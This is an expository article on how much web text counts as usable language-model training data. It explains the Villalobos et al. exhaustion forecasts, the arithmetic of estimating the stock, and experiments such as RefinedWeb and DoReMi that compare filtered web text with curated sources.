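# Quality thresholds and how much web text counts as usable training data

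## What a text stock is and why it needs a quality threshold

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text comes next. It acquires most of that ability in pretraining, the first phase of its development, when developers train it on a very large and general collection of text, most of it from the public web. People have written only a finite amount of such text, so forecasters have tried to estimate when a single training run will use all of it.

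The best-known estimate of when training text will run out comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a paper led by researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. Its first version separated a small stock of high-quality text from a large stock of low-quality text and estimated when each would run out. In 2024 the researchers rewrote the paper around a single stock of web text, which they expected language models to use up between 2026 and 2032, with 80% confidence (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024). Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for AI research, still cites that range in its *AI Index Report 2026*, next to claims by leading researchers that high-quality text has already run out. Both could be true, because the date depends heavily on which text counts as good enough to train on.

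### Tokens, datasets and stocks

Forecasters count text in tokens, the units in which a language model processes text. A token can be a whole word, a piece of a word, or sometimes a single character, and in English it averages about 0.8 of a word. Words would be a poor unit because some languages do not put spaces between them and computer code has no clear equivalent. Storage size is also a poor unit because it depends on how much the file is compressed.

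The weakness of counting text in tokens is that the count depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits the text. Villalobos and colleagues ran three common tokenizers over 1,000 random web pages and got similar averages of 621, 645 and 653 tokens per page. The type of text matters more. One of OpenAI's tokenizers averages about 4.4 characters per token on web pages but only 2.25 on a set of mathematics problems. Some tokenizers give every digit its own token, and *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) reports that the one in Alibaba's Qwen models does this. Such differences might double or halve an estimate for some unusual body of text, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in the forecast.

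A stock is text that exists, and a dataset is the usually far smaller amount that a developer has gathered for one training run. People often confuse these with a third quantity, the number of tokens the model processes during training, which exceeds the size of the dataset whenever the run makes more than one full pass, or epoch, over it. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a report on a Tamil language model, gives separate counts for the cleaned text in its sources, the unique tokens in the finished dataset, and the tokens drawn in training, including repeats. Our World in Data (2026) likewise counts each piece of training data once, however many times a model trains on it.

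Training datasets typically contain 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Meta used 15 trillion (15T) for Llama 3 in 2024, and Alibaba disclosed 36T for Qwen3. These totals do not show how much of the data is repetition. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped publishing dataset sizes for several of their largest recent models.

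Most open datasets begin with Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages run by a non-profit of the same name founded in 2007. The archive holds over 300 billion pages, but the crawler revisits popular pages, and Common Crawl warns that duplicates make the number of captures higher than the number of distinct addresses or distinct contents. Of the 2.14 billion pages in the August 2026 crawl, only 0.7 billion came from addresses that no earlier crawl had visited (*August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues found about 75 billion unique addresses in an archive of more than 250 billion pages.

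A new web address can carry old text, such as a news agency story that fifty newspapers have printed. Dataset builders therefore deduplicate, removing identical or nearly identical documents and passages. Common Crawl also misses a good deal of social media because it does not reach pages that require a login.

### The exhaustion date as a crossing of two curves

Researchers expected larger models to need more text because Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that, for a fixed amount of training compute, the best result comes from about 20 tokens per parameter. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP, and parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. A developer who follows this "compute-optimal" rule enlarges the model and the dataset together as the compute budget grows.

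The rule turns a forecast of compute into a forecast of text. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter per token, so a budget of C operations implies a dataset of

D = √(20C / 6)

tokens. A hundred times more compute calls for ten times more text. Villalobos and colleagues average this projection with a plain extrapolation of past dataset sizes. Real developers often go well past 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model with more training text is cheaper to run afterwards. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 had about 214. That habit, called overtraining, brings the date forward.

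The stock of text also grows, but slowly. In a December 2024 feature for Nature, Nicola Jones reported that usable text on the internet increases by less than 10% a year, while training datasets more than double. At those rates, datasets will eventually match the stock, however large it is today. The exhaustion date is the year in which this happens, and the central estimate is 2028. A training run at that point would use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which corresponds to about 400T tokens under the formula, and Villalobos and colleagues place the crossing there.

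A text stock is exhausted when developers can no longer enlarge the dataset by collecting more of the same kind of material. The word "exhaustion" is slightly misleading, because training does not consume text and the next model can learn from the same pages as the last. Developers could still enlarge the model on a fixed dataset, although Villalobos and colleagues expect the gains from doing so to level off.

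### How the raw stock comes out at 510 trillion tokens

The height of the stock curve starts from a raw stock: all the tokens in a body of text before anyone rejects a page or counts one twice. For the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list, Villalobos and colleagues compute it as

raw stock = pages × bytes of text per page × tokens per byte

and then let the result grow by somewhere between 0% and 10% a year.

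The number of pages is the hardest input to estimate because Google does not publish a list of the pages it indexes. The researchers chose 100 words of widely differing frequency, measured how common each was in a large sample of web documents, and looked up how many results Google reported for each. If a word occurs in one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The estimates from the 100 words had a median of 250 billion pages and a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion. They also depend on the source of the result counts, which the researchers took from Google's programming interface. The ordinary search page shows counts about half as large for the same words.

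The estimate uses 7,000 bytes of plain text per page, based on Common Crawl data in which the average page held about 6,100 bytes in 2013 and 8,200 in 2021. Plain text includes only the words a visitor could read, while most of a page is code and markup. Common Crawl announced that its October 2026 crawl contained 2.16 billion pages and 371 tebibytes, or roughly 189,000 bytes per page. Anyone who used archive sizes alone would therefore greatly overestimate the text stock.

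The last input is 4 bytes per token, with an interval from 2 to 5, so each byte contributes a quarter of a token. The central values then give

250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440T tokens.

The published median is 510T. It differs from the product of the central values because Villalobos and colleagues used a Monte Carlo simulation. They gave each input a probability distribution, drew a value at random from each, multiplied the draws, and repeated this many times. A lopsided input range can pull the median of the results away from the simple product. The most likely cause here is the range of 2 to 5 bytes per token, which extends proportionally much further below 4 than above it. Using 3.2, the geometric midpoint of that range, instead of 4 would by itself raise the product to about 550T.

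The 70T gap is small compared with the uncertainty, since the 95% interval runs from 130T to 2,100T, a factor of sixteen. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the page count, whose own interval spans a factor of twelve. The paper gives two other raw stocks besides the indexed web.

| Raw stock | What it covers | Median | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | Pages in the public archive | 130T | 100T to 260T |
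| Indexed web | Pages that search engines list | 510T | 130T to 2,100T |
| Whole web | The indexed web plus text that search engines cannot reach | 3,100T | 1,900T to 5,200T |

The Common Crawl estimate is the most reliable because its unique web addresses can be counted. There are 75 billion of them, which at 7,000 bytes each and 4 bytes per token gives about 131 trillion tokens. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* also puts the archive at "100+ trillion tokens", but that figure is so imprecise that it is only weak confirmation.

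For the whole web, Villalobos and colleagues based their estimate on the number of internet users instead. They estimated from platform statistics that users uploaded between 180T and 500T tokens in 2024, scaled that amount by the number of users in each other year, and added up the years. This assumes, for simplicity, that the average user has always written about as much as in 2024. The total includes closed platforms such as Facebook, where training would raise serious privacy and legal problems, and they treat it as an upper bound on the indexed web. Jones gave the same number in Nature for all the text on the internet. It is about six times the stock from which the forecast starts.

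### From raw stock to effective stock

None of the three raw figures measures how much text a developer would want to use. Much of the text on the web doesn't improve a model's performance, and some of it makes performance worse. Villalobos and colleagues expect, for example, that a model trained mainly on books or Wikipedia would outperform one trained purely on YouTube comments. They acknowledge that no standard measure of quality exists, so their working definition is that one dataset is of higher quality than another of similar size if training on it gives better performance.

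That definition ranks whole datasets, and only after someone has trained on them. A developer with billions of pages has to decide about each page beforehand. So the developer uses a filter, a program that applies rules or gives every document a score, and sets a quality threshold below which it rejects the document. The fraction of tokens that gets through is the retention share. Repetition then works in the opposite direction, because a second pass over good text still teaches the model something. Putting the pieces together gives

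effective stock = raw stock × retention share × repetition multiplier.

The retention share lies between 0 and 1, and the repetition multiplier is 1 or more. The multiplier converts repeated passes into an equivalent amount of new text, so it is smaller than the number of passes once the returns start to fall. An effective stock is the amount of fresh text that would train a model as well as the filtered text does with repeats. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the effective stock of the indexed web is about 300T tokens, with a 90% interval from 100T to 1,000T.

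Because the factors multiply, an error in any one of them changes the result by the same proportion. Ignoring repetition, a filter that keeps a tenth of the indexed web's 510T tokens leaves 51T, while one that keeps four tenths leaves 204T, and the developer of either filter could call what remains "high-quality text". The base of the fraction matters just as much. If an earlier cleaning step has already removed four fifths of the crawl, a filter that keeps half of its input leaves a tenth of the original.

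Better counting could narrow the estimate of the first factor, and experiments can measure how much a model gains from repeated passes. The retention share is harder to settle because the developer partly chooses it. It depends on how the filter scores a page and on what the developer would otherwise train on. A mediocre page may be worth rejecting when there are plenty of better ones, but worth keeping when the only alternative is to repeat the good pages.

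## How the 2022 forecast divided language data into two stocks

Villalobos and colleagues published the first version of their forecast in October 2022. They knew of no research on the trade-off between better and worse training data, so they estimated two stocks, one of the kind of text that developers already trained on and one of practically all text.

The 2022 forecast gave no rate for converting low-quality text into an equivalent amount of high-quality text, and a lot depended on that rate. The central estimates were 9T words of high-quality text and 740T words of low-quality text. (The 2022 version counts in words, and 9T words are about 11T tokens.) If a model learns a twentieth as much from a low-quality word as from a high-quality one, the low-quality stock is worth 37T high-quality words, four times as much as the high-quality stock. The high-quality stock would matter more only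 if a low-quality word were worth less than about an eightieth of a high-quality one. A fixed rate is too simple, because the value of low-quality text probably falls as a model trains on more of it, but even a rough rate would have let the researchers forecast a single date.

### Why the question came up in 2022

In 2022, a few months after Hoffmann and colleagues published their compute-optimal rule, the blogger nostalgebraist used it to argue that training data would soon become the bottleneck for larger language models. The post, *chinchilla's wild implications*, is named after Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues had trained to test their rule. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) give this post as the background to their work in *Will we run out of ML data?*, a summary of the forecast on Epoch AI's website.

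The argument used an equation that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted to their experiments, which predicts how badly a model will do at guessing the next token:

error = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are fitted constants. E is the error that no model can avoid. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the dataset grows. Once the model is very large, the second term is close to zero and only more text reduces the error.

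Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling*, a later attempt to replicate the fit, describes the published constants as a poor fit, so any exact figure derived from them is doubtful. The general argument is less affected because it needs only a third term large enough to matter.

To predict when the bottleneck would occur, Villalobos and colleagues had to decide which text counted as suitable and estimate how much of it existed.

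### What counted as high-quality text

By 2022, papers on language models often referred to "high-quality text", usually giving Wikipedia as an example but no definition. Villalobos and colleagues looked at what developers had put into three datasets: The Pile, which is public; MassiveText, which DeepMind built for its Gopher model; and the dataset behind Google's PaLM model. They concluded that the sources in all three contained text that had passed some kind of usefulness filter. Scientific papers go through peer review, and Wikipedia has dedicated editors who remove bad material. A web page may be included because many users engaged with it, as when OpenAI built the training set for GPT-2 from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

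This working definition depends on whether people selected a text before any developer saw it, while the 2024 definition depends on how well a model performs after training on it. The older definition is easier to apply because a researcher can count peer-reviewed papers without training a model. But reviewers and Reddit users choose for human readers, and their choices may not match what a language model learns most from. For example, the definition includes a badly written paper in a weak journal but excludes a careful explanation on a forum where nobody votes.

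The definition of high-quality data includes web text, though later accounts tend to omit this. Quach (2024), in *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, reported after speaking to Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, that the analysts had at first considered only text from reputable sources that people had edited for accuracy, such as news articles and Wikipedia pages. But Villalobos and colleagues later explained that they had modelled high-quality data as a roughly even mix of scraped web pages and curated sources, meaning text that an institution or community had selected, such as papers and books. The weak point was how they estimated the amount of web text.

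### Counting code, papers and books

Counting every web page that had attracted enough engagement would have been very hard, so Villalobos and colleagues counted three sources they could find figures for and scaled up the total to allow for everything else.

For code, the researchers began with GitHub, the largest website where programmers share their projects. It archived 21 terabytes of public projects in 2020. Software Heritage, another archive, holds 13 billion source files, which at 5 kilobytes each come to 65 terabytes. But much of a project's size comes from stored copies of earlier versions. In MassiveText, 3.1 terabytes of projects corresponded to 844 gigabytes of code, so the researchers estimated that about a quarter of the total was source code. They counted 200 billion words per terabyte, so a quarter of 21 to 65 terabytes is 1.05 to 3.25 trillion words. The published range is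 wider, 0.32 to 4.2 trillion, and the appendix does not show the steps in between.

The 2022 forecast used a range of 0.6T to 1T words for scientific papers. The top of the range was based on an earlier study, which estimated that 114 million English-language scientific articles were on the web in 2014. The Web of Science, a large index of journals, listed 55 million papers from before 2014 and 82 million in all, an increase of about half. If the rest of the literature grew at the same pace, there were up to 170 million papers by 2022. At 6,000 words each, that makes about 1T words.

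Books needed two separate estimates. The first began with a figure of 1 million books published in 1996 and let it grow by 4% a year for 25 years, to 2.6 million. The appendix then remarks, with unusual candour for a research paper, "But I don't trust this estimate", and mentions other unreliable sources that put the number anywhere from 500,000 to 4 million. If annual output has always grown at a steady rate, the number of books ever published equals this year's output divided by the natural logarithm of the growth factor. For 2.6 million books and 4% growth, that is

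2.6 million ÷ ln(1.04) ≈ 66 million books.

The researchers estimated that between 2% and 20% of these books exist in digital form, or 1.3 to 13 million. Their second estimate was more direct. Amazon's Kindle shop had 12 million e-books and the Internet Archive's digital library had 20 million books, so the number of digital books was probably between 10 and 30 million. The researchers averaged the two estimates, assumed 100,000 words per book, and arrived at 0.62T to 1.8T words.

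The three ranges add up to a total of about 1.5T to 7T words. Most of that spread comes from code, whose upper figure is thirteen times the lower one. Words are also a less meaningful unit for code than for the other categories. Villalobos and colleagues note that tokenizers compress code less well than ordinary prose, so the same stock of code would look larger if they had counted it in tokens.

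### From a count of books to an amount of web text

In the datasets of the time, books, papers and code together made up between 30% and 50% of the text. The researchers assumed that the whole high-quality stock had the same composition. They could then calculate

high-quality stock = (code + papers + books) ÷ their share of the stock.

If the three sources together contain 3.6T words and make up 40% of the stock, the stock is 3.6T ÷ 0.4 = 9T words, which matches the published central estimate. The published interval is 4.6T to 17T words. Combining the most extreme inputs would give a wider interval, from about 3T to 23T, but the inputs are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once. The researchers also assumed that the stock grows by 4% a year.

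In this worked case, 5.4T of the 9T words belong to web pages, news and other sources that nobody counted. They are included because existing datasets contained one and a half words of such material for every word of books, papers and code. The formula does not use the size of the web, so the estimated high-quality stock would still be 9T words if the web were ten times as large. But if somebody discovered another 0.8T words of scientific papers, the estimate would rise by 2T words, because another 1.2T words of web pages and other uncounted text would also be classed as high-quality.

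The assumed share is also something dataset builders choose. *The Pile* (2021) introduced a dataset of the same name, with 22 parts totalling 825 gibibytes. The part extracted from Common Crawl, called Pile-CC, accounts for 227 gibibytes, or 27.5%. But the builders wanted models to train more often on the better parts, so one full pass over the dataset includes Pile-CC once, a collection of digitised books one and a half times, and medical papers from PubMed Central twice. This reduces Pile-CC to 18.1% of the training text and raises PubMed Central from 10.9% to 14.4%.

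The estimated stock depends heavily on the assumed share of curated text. With 3.6T words of books, papers and code, a share of 50% gives a stock of 7.2T words and a share of 30% gives 12T. A share of 10% would have given 36T. Because the formula divides by this share, it doesn't work for a dataset made entirely of filtered web pages, where the share is zero. In 2023 other researchers built such a dataset and found that it could outperform curated ones.

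The researchers treated the common mix of sources as a limit without evidence that departing from it would do harm. Their method is still defensible as an estimate of how far a dataset can grow if its composition stays as it was in 2022, because the supply of books and papers would then limit the total. Developers might have had good grounds to keep that composition, since a model trained on little besides web pages could turn out worse at science or at long documents.

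That limit was strict compared with later counts of the web. The 5.4T words are roughly 6.8T tokens, or about 5% of the 130T tokens that the 2024 version estimates for Common Crawl. The share is somewhat lower once news and other material are taken out of the 5.4T. This strictness resulted from the arithmetic, not from anyone in 2022 choosing such a strict filter for the web as a whole.

### Five estimates of the low-quality stock

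Villalobos and colleagues did not trust any single method for estimating the larger stock, so they built five models and combined them. Some of these models estimate how much new text is produced each year, and the researchers added up those yearly amounts to get a stock.

| Model | What it counts | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded speech | Words that people say or write and that pass through a digital device | 5,000 to 20,000 words per person per day, of which 0.5% to 50% pass through a device | 160,000 to 2.6 million words per person per year |
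| Internet users | Everything that people upload | 10,000 to 100,000 words per user per year | Grows with population and internet access |
| Popular platforms | YouTube, Twitter and blogs, scaled up to the whole internet | These three make up 5% to 40% of the internet's text | 8.9T to 110T words per year |
| Indexed websites | Sites that search engines list | Tens of billions of sites with 500 to 50,000 words each | 10T to 1,000T words in total |
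| Common Crawl | New text in the monthly crawls | Half of the text in each crawl is new | 8.3T to 44T words per year |

The researchers' own footnotes show that the inputs are rough. For popular platforms, they used 500 hours of video uploaded to YouTube every minute, a figure they describe as several years old; 500 million tweets a day; and 7.5 million blog posts a day, a figure supported mainly by its repetition on many websites. Some of the arithmetic is also loose, since 500 million tweets a day at 50 words each come to about 9T words a year, while the appendix gives an upper figure of 20T.

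The recorded-speech model gives by far the largest numbers. Even its lower figure of 160,000 words per person makes 1,280T words a year for 8 billion people, which is more than the central estimate for the whole stock. The total is so high because it includes phone conversations, text messages and video meetings. Most of those words are private, and many are never saved, so a developer could not train on them. The Common Crawl model is at the opposite end because it counts only pages that anyone can download.

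Combining models of such different things gave a central estimate of 740T words, with a 90% interval from 69T to 71,000T, a factor of about a thousand. The high-quality interval spans a factor of less than four, but its narrowness depends on the assumption that the 2022 recipe correctly defines good text. The interval accounts for errors in counting books and code but not for an error in that definition, so it doesn't show that the researchers understood good text much better than text in general.

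The 2022 estimate of 740T words has held up fairly well, given its wide uncertainty interval. It falls between the 2024 version's estimates for the indexed web (510T tokens, or about 410T words) and the whole web (3,100T tokens, or about 2,500T words).

The name "low-quality" is misleading because this stock includes good text as well as bad. None of the five models used to estimate it excludes text for being good. The Common Crawl model counts every new page in the archive, however well written, and the internet-user model counts careful encyclopedia entries as well as insults. In their summary, Villalobos and colleagues describe the stock more accurately as "the total stock of data", and they estimate the high-quality part separately. (In the full paper, the caption of the table listing the five models adds to the confusion by calling them estimates of high-quality data.) The high-quality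 stock is therefore part of the low-quality one and makes up little more than 1% of it. Subtracting it would hardly change the total, but the name affects how people read the low-quality date, which is when developers would run out of text if they accepted text of any quality.

### The exhaustion dates

To find the dates, the researchers compared each stock with two projections of dataset size. The historical projection continued the past growth of training datasets. Epoch had found that the largest high-quality text datasets grew by 0.23 orders of magnitude a year, or about 70%, over three decades, according to *Will We Have Enough Data?*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The compute projection applied the compute-optimal rule to the computing power that developers were likely to have. Villalobos and colleagues added it because they thought the historical trend had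 benefited from an abnormally large increase in compute during the previous decade.

The medians are in decimal years, so 2024.5 means the middle of 2024. The brackets hold 90% intervals.

| Stock | Historical projection | Compute projection |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality language data | 2024.5 (2023.5 to 2025.7) | 2024.1 (2023.2 to 2025.3) |
| Low-quality language data | 2032.4 (2028.4 to 2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6 to 2048.9) |

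Under the historical projection the two stocks run out about 8 years apart, and under the compute projection about 16. Much of the gap comes from the difference in size between the stocks. The compute projection reaches the small stock a few months earlier than the historical one but reaches the large stock eight years later, so its curve must start higher and climb more slowly. It probably starts higher because many developers in 2022 still used less text than the new rule recommended. It climbs more slowly because growth in compute was expected to slow.

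The paper summarises these dates differently in different places. In the abstract, high-quality text runs out before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. The list of takeaways gives a wider range for high-quality text, 2023 to 2027. In the conclusion, high-quality text runs out by 2026 and language data in general between 2030 and 2040. That last range fits the historical projection but excludes most of the compute projection, whose median is after 2040. These differences don't change the substance of the forecast, but they explain why later articles cite different years for it.

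Villalobos and colleagues attached strong caveats to the forecast. They called it unrealistic to assume that trends in data use and production would continue without major innovations in data efficiency, meaning how much a model learns from a given amount of text. They also suggested that developers short of high-quality text might trade quality for quantity, or use learned metrics, which are scores from a trained program, to find good text in poor sources. If such metrics worked, the boundary between the two stocks would no longer be fixed, because each better filter would move part of the 740T words into the smaller stock.

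They also estimated only about a 20% chance that a shortage of training data would significantly slow the growth of models by 2040, an informal judgement based on a poll of some members of the Epoch team. This makes the table hard to read as a prediction of trouble. Although the group's 90% intervals had good text running out by the end of 2025, they evidently expected developers to find a way around the small stock.

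Llama 3's 2024 training set of 15T tokens, or about 12T words, exceeded the 2022 forecast's central estimate of 9T words. Qwen3's 36T tokens, or about 29T words, exceeded the upper end of 17T. These totals may include repeated text and kinds of text that the 2022 estimate left out. Still, the forecast was roughly right about when datasets would reach the estimated size, and they kept growing afterward.

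### How the press reported the forecast

Early coverage reported both stocks. In December 2022, Ausick's *We'll Run Out of Words Before We Run Out of Oil* gave the forecast ranges for when the data would run out, 2030 to 2050 for language data and 2023 to 2027 for the high-quality part, and compared them with estimates for oil, gas and coal. The DeepLearning.AI article explained the relation between the stocks better than their names do. It said developers could gain a few years by compromising on quality, because the supply is far larger if it includes unedited sources such as social media posts and transcribed speech.

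Later articles often left out the forecast for low-quality data. The Week's *All-powerful, ever-pervasive AI is running out of internet* reported that AI could exhaust all the high-quality language data on the internet "as soon as 2026". The paper's abstract had said "before 2026", and both medians were in 2024, so the article presented a year near the late end of the forecast as the earliest one. Readers of such summaries could well conclude that language models would have nothing left to train on, although the dates for the low-quality stock were in the 2030s and 2040s. An Associated Press story from June 2024, which PBS published as *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out*, likewise cited the 2022 study for its 2026 cutoff for high-quality text.

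The forecast was most prominent after the team that made it had begun to abandon it. In April 2024, Stanford HAI reprinted the table of dates in its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* and said that developers could deplete the stock of high-quality language data "by 2024" and the stock of low-quality data "within two decades". The news stories that followed focused on the first claim.

Sevilla told Quach that same week that Epoch was preparing new estimates and now expected public text to last another five or six years. The researchers had become less sure that training only on high-quality text was important. Sevilla thought broader kinds of text might be less useful per word but still good enough to keep datasets growing.

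## Evidence that filtered web text can match curated sources

The 2022 forecast assumed that a good dataset needs a large share of books, papers and code. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) challenged the prevailing view that web pages alone could not produce a powerful model. Developers who held this view mixed in curated sources and often repeated them up to five times.

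This belief had some experimental support. *The Pile* compared three models with 1.3 billion parameters each. One was trained on a sample of The Pile, another on CC-100, a filtered web dataset, and the third on English pages from Common Crawl with no quality filter. Each sample was about 40 gigabytes, so the datasets differed in content but not size.

| Training text | Bits per byte on text from The Pile (lower is better) | Accuracy on LAMBADA |
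|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 0.94 | 50.1% |
| CC-100 | 1.33 | 49.7% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl | 1.13 | 43.8% |

Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts unseen text, since the text takes fewer bits to encode when the predictions are better. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

The model trained on The Pile predicted the test text far better than the model trained on CC-100, but that text also came from The Pile. Its biggest advantages were on scientific papers, code and mathematics, which are scarce on ordinary web pages. On the test text drawn from web pages, its loss was 1.00 bits per byte, against 1.09 for the CC-100 model, and the two models scored almost the same on LAMBADA.

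CC-100 was also a poor representative of filtered web text. Its filter compared each page with Wikipedia and rejected pages that were too different or too similar. The model trained on CC-100 predicted The Pile's text worse than the one trained on unfiltered pages. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a well-chosen web page is worth less than a page from a book, although it is good evidence that a model needs code in its training data to become good at code.

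### The RefinedWeb experiment

Penedo and colleagues, mainly at the AI company LightOn and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, had a practical reason to question the belief. Under the compute-optimal rule, a model the size of GPT-3 needs about 3.5 trillion tokens, ten times as many as the largest public English datasets then contained. Collecting that much text source by source would have taken a lot of work. They also cited the 2022 forecast as a warning that good text might run short.

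They therefore built RefinedWeb, an English dataset of about 5 trillion tokens drawn entirely from Common Crawl. They cleaned it with simple rules and unusually strict deduplication. They also blocked Wikipedia, arXiv and other common curated sources, because they expected developers to add those separately. This made the later comparison more demanding, since RefinedWeb couldn't benefit from the text on those sites.

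In the main comparison, Penedo and colleagues trained models with the same design and training settings on different datasets. They trained models of 1 billion parameters on 27 billion tokens and models of 3 billion parameters on 60 billion tokens. The datasets were RefinedWeb, The Pile, and three older web datasets (C4 and two editions of OSCAR). They averaged each model's accuracy across six zero-shot tasks, in which a model gets a question without worked examples. The tasks included choosing a sensible ending for a passage, working out what a pronoun refers to, and answering science questions.

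| Training dataset | Type | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Mostly curated | 53.4% | 57.9% |
| OSCAR, 2022 edition | Web | 52.7% | 55.9% |
| OSCAR, 2021 edition | Web | 55.0% | 59.1% |
| C4 | Web | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| RefinedWeb | Web | 56.2% | 59.8% |

The RefinedWeb models beat those trained on The Pile by 2.8 points at the smaller size and 1.9 at the larger. Random guessing on these tasks would score about 37%, so a difference of two or three points is more substantial than it looks. Chance probably doesn't explain these differences either. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), a report on the larger models the team had developed the dataset for, gives the same scores and estimates that chance often produces differences of up to 0.7 points but seldom more than 1.4.

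C4, which dates from 2019, beat The Pile at both model sizes by more than the noise would explain, and its half-point gap to RefinedWeb is too small to be conclusive. RefinedWeb may therefore be no better per token than web text that developers already had. But it is about fourteen times as large as C4, which has only some 360 billion tokens. For a forecast of how much usable text exists, RefinedWeb's half-point lead matters less than its evidence that text of this quality was available in trillions of tokens.

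Penedo and colleagues then trained models of 1.3 and 7.5 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens of RefinedWeb and tested them on up to 18 tasks. These models outperformed published models trained on The Pile and roughly matched GPT-3 models of similar size, which OpenAI had trained on a private mixture of web pages and books. Models from different developers differ in much more than their data, so the team also trained its own 1.3-billion-parameter model on The Pile. That model did about as well as another group's Pile model but worse than the one trained on RefinedWeb. These longer runs were too expensive to repeat, so the random variation at this scale is unknown.

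### Separating the source from the cleaning

RefinedWeb and The Pile differ in their sources and in how thoroughly their builders cleaned them. To help separate these effects, we can use a version of The Pile that Penedo and colleagues ran through their own filters and deduplication, after adjusting a few rules that would have deleted books and code. The scores below are for models with 1 billion parameters.

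| Cleaning by the RefinedWeb team | The Pile | RefinedWeb's web pages |
|---|---|---|
| No further cleaning | 53.4% | 52.7% |
| Filtering | 54.2% | 54.3% |
| Filtering and deduplication | 55.2% | 56.2% |

Cleaning The Pile closed 1.8 points of the 2.8-point gap. The comparison isn't quite even, because The Pile's builders had already done some filtering and deduplication. Still, when the two kinds of text are treated similarly, models trained on them score within about a point of each other at every stage, so cleaning accounts for most of the well-known result.

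The last point might come from the text itself or from text extraction, the step that separates an article's words from the menus and advertisements around it. Penedo and colleagues extracted text from the original pages with a better tool, whereas C4 and OSCAR started from ready-made text files that often include menus and advertisements. The Pile used another tool for its web pages. Nobody tested a change in extraction alone, so its share of the gain is unknown. The researchers suspected that later cleaning cannot fully repair a bad extraction.

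The benefit of deduplication is less certain for curated text than for web text. Penedo and colleagues found that it raised The Pile's score by 1.1 points, but the Pythia team trained models on The Pile with and without duplicates and saw hardly any difference. Part of the disagreement may be because Penedo and colleagues removed 45% of the dataset and the Pythia team about 30%. It may also be that repeated spam does more harm than repeated papers.

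*RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a paper on choosing data mixtures, provides better evidence on the source itself. It trained models of 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens from the 17 parts of The Pile that had no copyright problems. The model trained with the weights chosen by The Pile's creators averaged 45.1 on 14 benchmarks. The model trained only on Pile-CC, the part taken from Common Crawl, averaged 46.8 and scored higher on ten of the 14. RefinedWeb's superior cleaning cannot explain the difference, because it was not applied to any of the text.

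One complication is that The Pile selected the pages in Pile-CC with a filter trained on curated web text, so human judgement about good writing influenced the selection even though nobody chose the individual pages. RefinedWeb doesn't have this problem because it avoided trained quality filters.

### Raising the web share of The Pile

In *DoReMi*, Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) looked for better proportions of The Pile's 22 parts. They trained a small reference model on the default mixture, then trained a second small model while continually shifting weight towards the parts where it lagged furthest behind the reference. They averaged these weights over the second run to get a new mixture, which they used to train a model of 8 billion parameters.

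The two web parts are Pile-CC and OpenWebText2, which collects pages that Reddit users had upvoted. The size of the small models affected how much the method favoured each part.

| Mixture | Pile-CC | OpenWebText2 | Both web parts | Average accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default weights | 11% | 12% | 24% | 20.0% |
| Weights from models of 280 million parameters | 61% | 10% | 71% | 26.6% |
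| Weights from models of 1 billion parameters | 12% | 33% | 45% | 22.4% |

The default share of Pile-CC is lower here than the 18.1% reported in The Pile paper because Xie and colleagues counted training examples instead of bytes. With the web share at 71%, the large model reached the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000.

Villalobos and colleagues cite Xie and colleagues as showing that a web share of 40–70% leads to substantially higher performance. That is a fair description of the outcome, but Xie and colleagues did not vary the web share alone. In the mixture with 71% web text, they also cut arXiv papers from 10.5% to 0.4% and raised philosophy papers from 0.3% to 2.7%. Some of the gain may have come from giving less weight to an overrepresented curated source, or more weight to an underrepresented one. The five tasks were mostly factual questions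 and reading comprehension, which physics papers are unlikely to help with much.

The prediction results are stronger evidence. The 8-billion-parameter model became better at predicting text from all 22 parts of The Pile, including arXiv and the code from GitHub, whose share had fallen by more than half. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable text both need few examples, which leaves room for text that improves prediction across all the sources. The effect was less complete in smaller models, and the 510-million-parameter model improved on only 15 of the 22 parts. The results suggest that the default mixture contained far more specialised text than the model needed, although the new mixture still included every specialised source.

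### What curated sources still add

Curated text can still come out ahead on some measures. In an appendix, Penedo and colleagues compare a model trained on The Pile with one trained on an early version of RefinedWeb. On text from The Pile, the Pile model scored 0.88 bits per byte and the RefinedWeb model scored 1.05, where lower is better. But on a small set of zero-shot tasks, the RefinedWeb model led by 47.1% to 43.7%. The older evidence for curated text and the newer evidence for web text can both be right, because the ranking of the two datasets depends on the measure used.

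The zero-shot tasks tested a fairly narrow set of skills (common sense, reading and general knowledge), in English and mostly with short questions. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* acknowledges that a web-only model would probably compare badly on code, that highly technical tasks may benefit from specialised text, and that books might help a model connect distant parts of a long document. Short questions would not measure that last benefit. The models in most of these comparisons were also small, and a larger model might benefit more from difficult material.

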